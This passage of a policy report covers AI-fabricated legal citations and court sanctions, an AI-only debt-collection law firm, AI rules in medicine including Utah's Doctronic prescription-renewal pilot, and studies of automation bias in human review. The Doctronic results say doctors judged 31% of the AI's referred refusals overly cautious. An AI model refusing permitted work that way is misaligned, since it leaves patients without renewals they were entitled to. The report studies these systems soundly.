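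Many financial penalties are small for litigation, like the £2,000 orders in England or the $3,000 sanctions in Delaware. The larger sums mostly cover other people's costs. A lawyer in Ontario had to pay the province's law society C$31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure in Canada. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

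The same judge had already ended the case as a sanction, a much heavier penalty that can fall on a client who had no way of checking the citations. The ordering of responsibility, authority and ability implies that judges should penalize the lawyer first and end a case only if the client knew about the false citations.

How a lawyer responds once AI errors are found seems to matter a good deal. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and referred the matter to the state bar. The headline of Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* suggests that the lack of an apology didn't help. A rule about citations alone would not cover invented evidence, such as the police testimony that ChatGPT made up in a New Mexico murder appeal. The state's highest court fined the lawyer in that case, as reported in The Jerusalem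 Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Counts of these cases usually come from a public database of court decisions kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in it at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to a vendor's blog (Vaquill, 2026). The total had tripled in just over nine months, growing by about five decisions a day.

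These figures don't show how often lawyers file invented citations. The database includes people who represent themselves, and it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. No one knows how many filings involve AI, so the share of them with invented citations could be falling while the count rises. Still, judging by the count, publicity and fines of a few thousand dollars don't seem to have stopped the problem.

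Automated citation checks might do more. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* also offers a reference checker that detects hallucinations. Courts could run every filing through such a tool and reject any brief with a citation that matches no known case. This would remove the easiest errors before a judge or an opponent wasted time on them. Lawyers could then focus their own checks on what software assesses less reliably, such as whether a real case supports the argument.

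### Garfield, a law firm built around an AI system

In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. Garfield guides businesses through the small claims process, up to trial, to recover unpaid debts. It handles debts of up to £10,000 and charges from £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* (2025).

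The SRA accepted Garfield with several limits. The system can't propose case law, which prevents the kind of fake citations that caused the trouble in Ayinde. It takes each step only with the client's approval. The firm has processes for checking quality and supervising the system, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase, and it must carry insurance. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. Garfield also gives no advice on the merits of a case, according to Legal Era.

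The client's authority to approve each step is a limited safeguard. A plumber who is owed £800 can confirm the amount and the customer's name, but probably can't tell whether the claim form is legally correct. The firm's solicitors have the legal knowledge to check the form, but they may never see it. A commentary published by the Law Society of Scotland describes the firm as a structure in which "the first move is not human input but human oversight".

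A similar firm would probably be unlawful in California once Senate Bill 574 takes effect, because it comes close to delegating the practice of law to AI. It would also have trouble in Italy, where human work must predominate.

### Answering for work that nobody reads line by line

A firm like this charges too little to have a solicitor read every letter. If a solicitor's time is worth £200 an hour, three minutes reading a letter cost £10, five times the £2 price of the service. A rule requiring a solicitor to read each letter would end the service at that price, and many small businesses would then write their own letters or give up on the debt. Their alternative to an AI system backed by a solicitor is often no lawyer at all.

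Reading every line does not guarantee quality. In the bank case, the papers with the invented citations went through a solicitor and a barrister before the court noticed. A firm that handles one kind of claim can correct a fault once and remove it from every later letter, which those two could not do. It can also check a sample, as Opinion 512 allows for contract summaries.

But the sample has to be large enough. Suppose that one letter in 500 demands the wrong sum. The chance of finding at least one bad letter among *n* letters picked at random is

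1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

A solicitor who reads 200 letters has only about a 33% chance of coming across the error. For a 95% chance, the solicitor would have to read about 1,500, and would also have to recognise the error. That number hardly changes among large firms, so a firm that sends 100,000 letters a year could reach 95% by reading 1.5% of them. A firm that sends 1,000 would have to read most of them. Sampling therefore suits firms that send many letters, and a regulator should be more wary of a small firm that claims to rely on it.

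The people most at risk are the debtors, who aren't Garfield's clients. A debtor who receives a wrong claim may not have a lawyer and may not reply. The court can then enter judgment by default, which can damage the debtor's credit record for six years. An AI system that repeats a mistake can harm hundreds of people this way before anyone complains, and the clients who got paid have little reason to report the mistake.

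Garfield's growth could also make it less clear who is responsible for its work. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that other law firms can offer Garfield under their own brand. When they do, each firm may leave the checking to the other, as in the X-ray example. The article also reports that Garfield was considering small housing disrepair claims next. These claims depend more on disputed facts than unpaid invoices do, so fewer of the errors will repeat in a pattern that a sample can reveal.

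On balance, letting a firm take responsibility for AI work that no solicitor has read seems acceptable where the documents are standardised, the harm is mostly financial and the firm can trace and correct every affected case. It would be a bad idea in criminal defence or asylum, where money can't make up for a lost case. Even for debt claims, the SRA could add a low-cost protection by giving anyone who receives an AI-written claim the right to ask for a named solicitor to read it. The court would not enter default judgment until the solicitor had replied.

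## Rules for doctors and therapists who use AI

Money can seldom make up for a wrong diagnosis, as it usually can for a wrong debt-collection letter, so health laws reserve more acts for licensed people. Suppose a 58-year-old woman sees her doctor about a fluttering heartbeat. Software reads her heart tracing, the doctor prescribes a blood thinner, her insurer has to approve a procedure, and she later looks for a therapist to treat her anxiety. The clearest AI rules for these four steps come from different places, so the example moves her between them.

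### Diagnosis

Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis, such as software that suggests a patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They may do so only if they stay within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids that use of AI, and they review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell the patient about the AI. Civil penalties range from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for some deliberate ones.

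A doctor can review the record without checking the diagnosis. For example, the doctor could read an AI-written paragraph about the heart tracing, find nothing wrong with it and never look at the tracing itself. The model clause for X-ray reports avoided this problem by requiring the radiologist to examine the image. Texas also makes review a condition of using AI for diagnosis, so a doctor who only uses AI to type up the conversation arguably has no duty to review under this section, though ordinary record-keeping rules still apply.

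China's rules are stricter for online consultations. Under the health authorities' 2022 trial rules on internet diagnosis and treatment, doctors must verify their identity before they see patients, and AI software may not impersonate them or treat patients in their place. Online care is for follow-up visits. If the doctor decides it is a first visit, or that the patient's condition has changed, the consultation must stop and the patient must go to a clinic or hospital. A new heartbeat problem would therefore need an in-person visit, whether a doctor or AI reads the tracing.

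An inspector can easily check the login, but it only proves that a doctor was there. The Chinese ban, like Italy's rule that doctors make every decision on diagnosis and treatment, does little to define how much thinking the doctor must do.

### Prescription

The same Chinese rules require the treating doctor to issue the prescription personally and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The word "automatically" is ambiguous. If software fills in the drug and dose and the doctor clicks once to confirm, a hospital can say the doctor issued the prescription, even if an inspector would say the software did. A rule that made doctors enter the drug and dose themselves would be clearer, but it would also bring back typing errors.

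US state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Renewals normally require a licensed professional too. The woman will probably take her blood thinner for years, so she will need many more renewals than new prescriptions. Utah chose renewals as the first part of prescribing to hand to software.

### Insurance approval

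When a doctor asks a California insurer to approve a treatment, such as an ablation for an irregular heart rhythm, the insurer's AI may not deny, delay or change that care on grounds of medical necessity. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves that decision for a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, who must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The AI tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

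The ban names only denials, delays and changes, so insurers can apparently still let software approve requests by itself. The statute also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, however, which could be read to forbid automatic approvals too. Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense because a cardiologist has still recommended an ablation that software wrongly approves, and the insurer bears the cost. A wrong refusal denies the patient a procedure that nobody who examined her has advised against.

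Older California rules help with enforcement. The insurer normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. If it refuses, it must give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible, and the patient can then ask for an independent medical review.

The SCHUFA problem can still arise if the software sorts requests into "approve" and "probably refuse" and drafts the refusals, because a clinician with 100 drafts to review may simply sign them. The statute sets no minimum time for each case, so to detect this a regulator would have to compare the drafts with the final decisions, as with the lenders' scores.

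A similar Texas rule from 2025 forbids an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Neither state's law covers everyone, because many large employers fund their own health plans, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

### Therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine a company that sells an "AI therapist" up to $10,000 per violation.

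Licensed therapists may still use AI for some of their work. It can book appointments, send reminders and handle bills. It can also help to keep client records and analyse anonymised data on a client's progress, as long as the therapist takes full responsibility for the output. If the therapist records or transcribes sessions for this purpose, the client must first receive written notice and consent. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only the therapist can approve it. Three things are off limits even with a therapist in charge:

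- AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions.
- AI may not communicate therapeutically with clients.
- AI may not detect emotions or mental states.

The ban on using AI to detect mental states may block useful warnings. It would seem to cover software that flags signs of suicidal thinking in a client's messages between sessions, and a therapist who sees clients for one hour a week might badly want that warning. A legislature could allow detection where its only effect is to alert the therapist.

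The Act also exempts publicly available self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy. This is sensible for books, but it is less clear how the exemption applies when someone describes a panic attack to a general chatbot. The chatbot doesn't call itself a therapist, but the conversation may look much like therapy. The law will probably remove products that advertise as therapy and leave alone most such conversations with general chatbots, which are likely to be far more numerous.

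Utah chose a lighter rule. Its 2025 law allows mental health chatbots but limits what they can do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### What medical bodies expect of the physician

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, published guidance on AI in April 2024. The guidance holds the physician responsible for the use of AI and for any harm that results. Doctors should be ready to explain why they followed an AI recommendation, and should document their reasons when they depart from one. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

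So the guidance asks for more paperwork from a doctor who disagrees with the AI than from one who agrees. This is a small example of the failure of motive in the six-item checklist. Boards could correct it by asking for a one-line reason in both cases.

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, takes a similar position. In its 2025 statement on AI, it calls for a licensed physician to stay in the loop and keep the final say over care. Neither body can give doctors more time, and a hospital that buys software to shorten appointments may leave them with the responsibility but very little control.

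### A bill that would let AI prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber of drugs if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it as a medical device and the state allows AI to prescribe (Workman, 2026, *Automating Licensed Professions*). The bill doesn't settle who is liable if the AI is wrong, or how humans stay involved.

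That omission matters more here than it would for ordinary software. A human prescriber has a licence that a board can revoke and, usually, insurance. The bill would give the AI system the prescriber's powers without requiring anyone to hold a licence or insurance for it, so the states would have to add those requirements. The FDA had authorised no AI chatbot by July 2026, so the bill would not have let any chatbot prescribe at that point. Like the two self-driving bills, it lapses if it doesn't pass by January 2027.

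### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, Utah let a company called Doctronic use a chatbot to renew prescriptions. It did so under a state programme that temporarily suspends particular rules for a company.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The chatbot is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

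The list of drugs started with 192 entries, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Most are common tablets for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, along with contraceptives and inhalers. The list contains no controlled substances. The state says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally set by blood tests. It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners the woman might be taking. The state later removed butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

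Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases. The signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets them out like this:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
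| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

So the pilot starts as an approval rule and ends close to an arrangement in which a named company answers for the results. The original threshold was low, since 250 patients across 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. The state has since changed the threshold to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group moves on. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true rate of serious errors of about 1.2%, or one in 83.

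#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew on clinical grounds and passed the case to a doctor, the doctors called 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

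The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had objected to, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. Even at 97%, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and both doctors would object to about 22 of them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. According to slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is encouraging if the independent evaluation confirms it.

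About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch. Its first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing requires a new decision by the state, which says it can grant up to two one-year extensions.

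#### Whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name and licence of a human physician. In its published answers, the state presents this as the core of accountability and says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched".

The agreement is less reassuring. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. A doctor who reads and approves the case presumably remains open to discipline. The waiver therefore favors the doctor who does less, and it makes the named prescriber something like the nominal human presence that Article 36 criticized.

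Patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI before they enrol patients. The October 2025 agreement requires only adequate "financial resources", so it would be worth adding the insurance requirement to it, with a minimum sum.

Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Someone should have reviewed the terms before the launch, but the proposal came four months after it.

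#### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot at once. They had learned of it only after it went live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each renewal "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That answered the board's worry about phase one, but its main worry was what comes after it. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

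### New prescriptions and other states

Utah also allows AI to issue first prescriptions, as well as renewals. Since September 2026, Nolla Health's system has been able to prescribe acne creams to adults based on photographs of the face and structured clinical data. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes stages much like Doctronic's, in which a doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then reviews those for the next 500 daily after they are issued. The system can choose only from approved treatments, and it cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne or pregnant patients. The pilot ends in October 2027.

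Acne cream is a sensible place to start because a bad choice usually causes sore skin, which the patient can see. For pilots that start new treatments, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires at least 95% agreement between the system and doctors before a company can apply to drop advance review. The system must also have stopped every time it should have. Doctronic's agreement lists matching doctors' decisions as a benchmark but doesn't specify a percentage.

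A state can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought that permission.

Texas and Wyoming also have programmes that waive rules for AI companies. Bills in Iowa and Idaho would go further and create a permanent licence, using a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI in medicine. In Iowa, a company would hold the licence (BillTrack50's *IA HSB766*, 2026) and a new "board of autonomous medical practice" would regulate it. The template, *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), requires insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover, a bond, a right to human review and the patient's informed consent, which it calls "Informed Consent to Innovation". Idaho's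 version also includes a liability waiver, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory insurance. Both bills went to committee in March 2026 and have no recorded progress since.

One advantage of licensing a company over Utah's waiver is that nobody has to pretend a distant doctor made the decision. The regulator can suspend the service for every patient at once, as California did with Waymo on its freeways. But a board that regulates only AI companies might come to depend on them for information and for its reason to exist, so it should include members with no stake in the industry's growth.

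### Access to care and someone to hold to account

The best argument for letting software renew prescriptions is that many people have no doctor to do it. In Utah, 22.1% of adults have no primary care provider, according to the state's memorandum, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links not taking medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

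Faster renewals could prevent fewer deaths than people who cite that last figure suggest. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription causes about 30% of the problem. That would be some 37,500 deaths, and the share includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal doesn't help.

The memorandum argues more convincingly that ordinary renewals are often careless. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. If the alternative to the chatbot is a clinician's hurried approval, the chatbot's questions may well be an improvement. The memorandum also concedes a weakness in this comparison. The pilot mainly covers long-term illness, where a patient's full history matters most, and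 the chatbot may see only a record of which drugs a pharmacy supplied.

The woman on apixaban could come to harm whether or not the chatbot renews her prescription. If she runs out while her cardiologist is booked for seven weeks, missed doses raise her risk of a stroke. If the chatbot renews the drug after she has developed a stomach ulcer, she could bleed badly. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, gave Perrone this kind of example and said that patients' situations have often changed after six months.

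The law may also be protecting the less accurate decision-maker. In a study of 500 telehealth consultations, Doctronic's AI and the human clinician chose the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Expert reviewers preferred the AI in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed. Doctronic's own scientists ran the study, and it covered urgent care, so it doesn't show that the AI is better at renewing a blood thinner. The pilot's agreement rates don't show this either, because a system scored on how often it matches doctors can't score higher than they do.

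A trial could settle more of this dispute than either side's examples. Utah could randomly assign prescription renewal requests to the chatbot or to usual care, then count strokes, bleeds, missed doses and emergency visits. Measuring rare harms would require tens of thousands of patients, so the trial could start with common drugs and outcomes that show up quickly, such as missed doses.

### Safeguards both sides would accept

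The two sides disagree less than the letters suggest. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania and a critic of the pilot, is open to AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. The medical board has offered to help find safe uses. The companies and the state already accept limited drug lists, consent, access to a human doctor on request, and medical review of each plan before launch.

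The state's memorandum proposed cautious rules for blood thinners. The chatbot would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days. The patient would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would review the case twice a year after that. The chatbot could not renew the drug without up-to-date laboratory results on file.

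They still disagree about whether human approval of each renewal should be a permanent requirement. Dennis Tibben, who lobbies for a group of independent physicians in Iowa, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that a person with health care training should serve as "a safety check". Nurses and physicians quoted in AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, a union article, object to the new kind of licence altogether. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes the resistance mainly to fears about income and jobs. Those fears may explain some of it, but they don't show that Smith is wrong about ulcers.

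The amount of review could reasonably depend on the drug. Software could renew an allergy spray or a cholesterol tablet with a doctor checking only a sample of renewals, while a doctor would still approve every renewal of a blood thinner until a trial showed that doing so no longer helped. Whichever drugs move to sampling, Utah should drop the waiver for doctors who only lend their names. It could instead require each company to appoint a licensed medical director who sets the chatbot's rules, reviews the sampled renewals, can take a drug off the list the same day, and can lose their licence for doing that job badly.

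## When human review fails

To test whether a doctor's approval protects patients, researchers can plant errors in AI advice and count how many of them doctors catch. Most experiments of this kind come from medicine, so they are only a rough guide to how well a lawyer or a benefits officer would catch errors.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, reports that the least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

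Real products are wrong much less often than that, and no patient depended on the readings, so we can learn little about an ordinary clinic from the size of the effect. But the experiment shows that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners.

A later trial used a real chatbot, ChatGPT, and 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the doctors got suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers had put a clinically significant error into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the paper on the trial, reports an average score of about 85% for the group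 given error-free suggestions and 73% for the other group.

All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't solve the problem. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which mainly requires the provider to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this focus on the provider neglects causes in the system's design and in the setting where people use it.

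In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians were given 16 questions each. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they abandoned 23 right answers while correcting 110 wrong ones.

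When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the AI's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but they suggest that citing a source can make a wrong answer harder to reject.

### How checking becomes a formality

Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in one draft report out of 300, and a radiologist checks 60 drafts a day. About one such mistake will reach the radiologist each working week. On the other drafts, careful and careless reading produce the same result, and careless reading is quicker. As reviewers become less vigilant, they approve drafts faster month by month, even though the software hasn't changed.

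AI prompts can also change where people look. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study is better evidence that this risk exists than of how large it is in ordinary screening. Pilots have the same difficulty as drivers and radiologists. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose crew didn't monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned.

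Time pressure makes this worse. In one of the trials described below, doctors using AI averaged ten and a half minutes per case. At that speed, 60 cases would take ten and a half hours, so most published results probably show reviewers at their best. The 44-doctor trial's registration, on MedPath, lists time limits, efficiency bonuses and fatigue as aggravating automation bias, but the trial didn't test them. An inspector might look for signs of rushed review, such as a dozen approvals within the same minute or a burst at the end of a shift.

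A reviewer may also have only the system's own record to check its output against. Suppose software writes up a consultation and leaves out that the patient's back pain began after a fall. The doctor who signs the note the next day checks the diagnosis against the note and finds that it fits. The sign of this failure is that the reviewer cites the system's record to justify agreeing with the system. Relying on a system's own record has already done great damage with ordinary accounting software. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, largely because the Horizon computer system showed money missing from their accounts.

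Reviewers also have an incentive to agree with the software, because agreeing usually takes less explaining than overriding it. Htin describes social workers who use software to predict risks to children. If they override it and a child comes to harm, people blame them for ignoring the data, but if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that instead. Sánchez notes that doctors face a similar problem with malpractice claims. One sign of this incentive is a drop in overrides just after a manager starts asking for written reasons.

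### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A doctor who gets used to AI may become worse at working without it, and so worse at noticing its errors. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor moves a camera through the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

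The study didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

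A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
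|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change in the Norwegian study was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. The results can't exclude a small loss of skill, but they are inconsistent, for either group, with a fall as large as the one in Poland, where the odds of detection fell by about 31% after adjustment. This doesn't refute the Polish result, because the two studies counted different things and several of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. But it makes a large and general loss of skill seem less likely.

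An employer could deal with the uncertainty at little expense by having doctors work without the software one day a month and tracking their detection rate. Lawyers and radiologists could do much the same.

### AI alone against doctors who use it

A doctor using AI can do worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked on difficult cases. Access made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 did far better on its own.

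Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors the same cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. This time the AI helped the doctors. They still scored slightly below the AI, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

According to the counts Chanda and colleagues published, their AI system was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better if they had accepted every answer it gave.

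| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

*The scoring differs between studies, so only the figures within a row are comparable.*

Automation bias can't explain these gaps, because doctors who always followed the AI would have matched it. The doctors also rejected good advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, they stuck with a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the AI showed them the right one.

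The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from several fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to beat that baseline when the human was better alone and to fall below it when the AI was.

Those experiments all dated from mid-2023 or earlier. Since then, AI has become better than humans at many more tasks. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared several models with physicians on about 150 primary care cases. Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for choosing the right tests and examinations, while the physicians scored 66.9. For choosing the first treatment, the scores were 86.6 and 61.2. Google's Gemini scored much closer to the physicians,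 so the advantage still depends on the model.

Doctors who use the newer models do benefit. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) added a randomised trial in April 2026, in which 101 US physicians wrote plans for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but worse ones than the leading models wrote alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages per case with GPT-5.4 on average, and often left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI.

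So the doctors knew useful things that the model had missed. The problem was combining their knowledge with the model's output, and a law requiring a doctor's approval does not solve it.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make things worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed or controversial systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by saying that an official makes the final decision, and it can blame that official when something goes wrong.

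EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so relying on them to filter out discrimination would have done little.

Green would replace individual oversight with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then have a say before the agency could use it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, although the agency could still test its reviewers when they have more time than they would on the job.

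Green's argument is strongest against rules that require no evidence. It goes too far if it means that reviewers protect nobody, since the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues resisted some of the AI's errors. An agency that must pay for competent reviewers may also decide that a bad system isn't worth buying.

In a September 2026 report, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights grouped the limits of human oversight with a lack of transparency and the lack of an effective remedy. These problems make each other worse. The committee found that people often don't know that AI has affected them, and that nobody can see why an opaque system produced its result. An official asked to review such a result therefore has little to examine, and the person affected may never ask for a review. The report's examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without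 reasonable cause.

The committee wants to move responsibility away from reviewers and their employers. It says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. It calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government made no commitments by its deadline for replying, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

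### Making errors visible

People review AI output well when checking it takes little effort. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that marked suspicious spots raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that this worked because the doctor could look at the marked spot and decide. A diagnosis is harder to review because checking it takes almost as much thought as making it.

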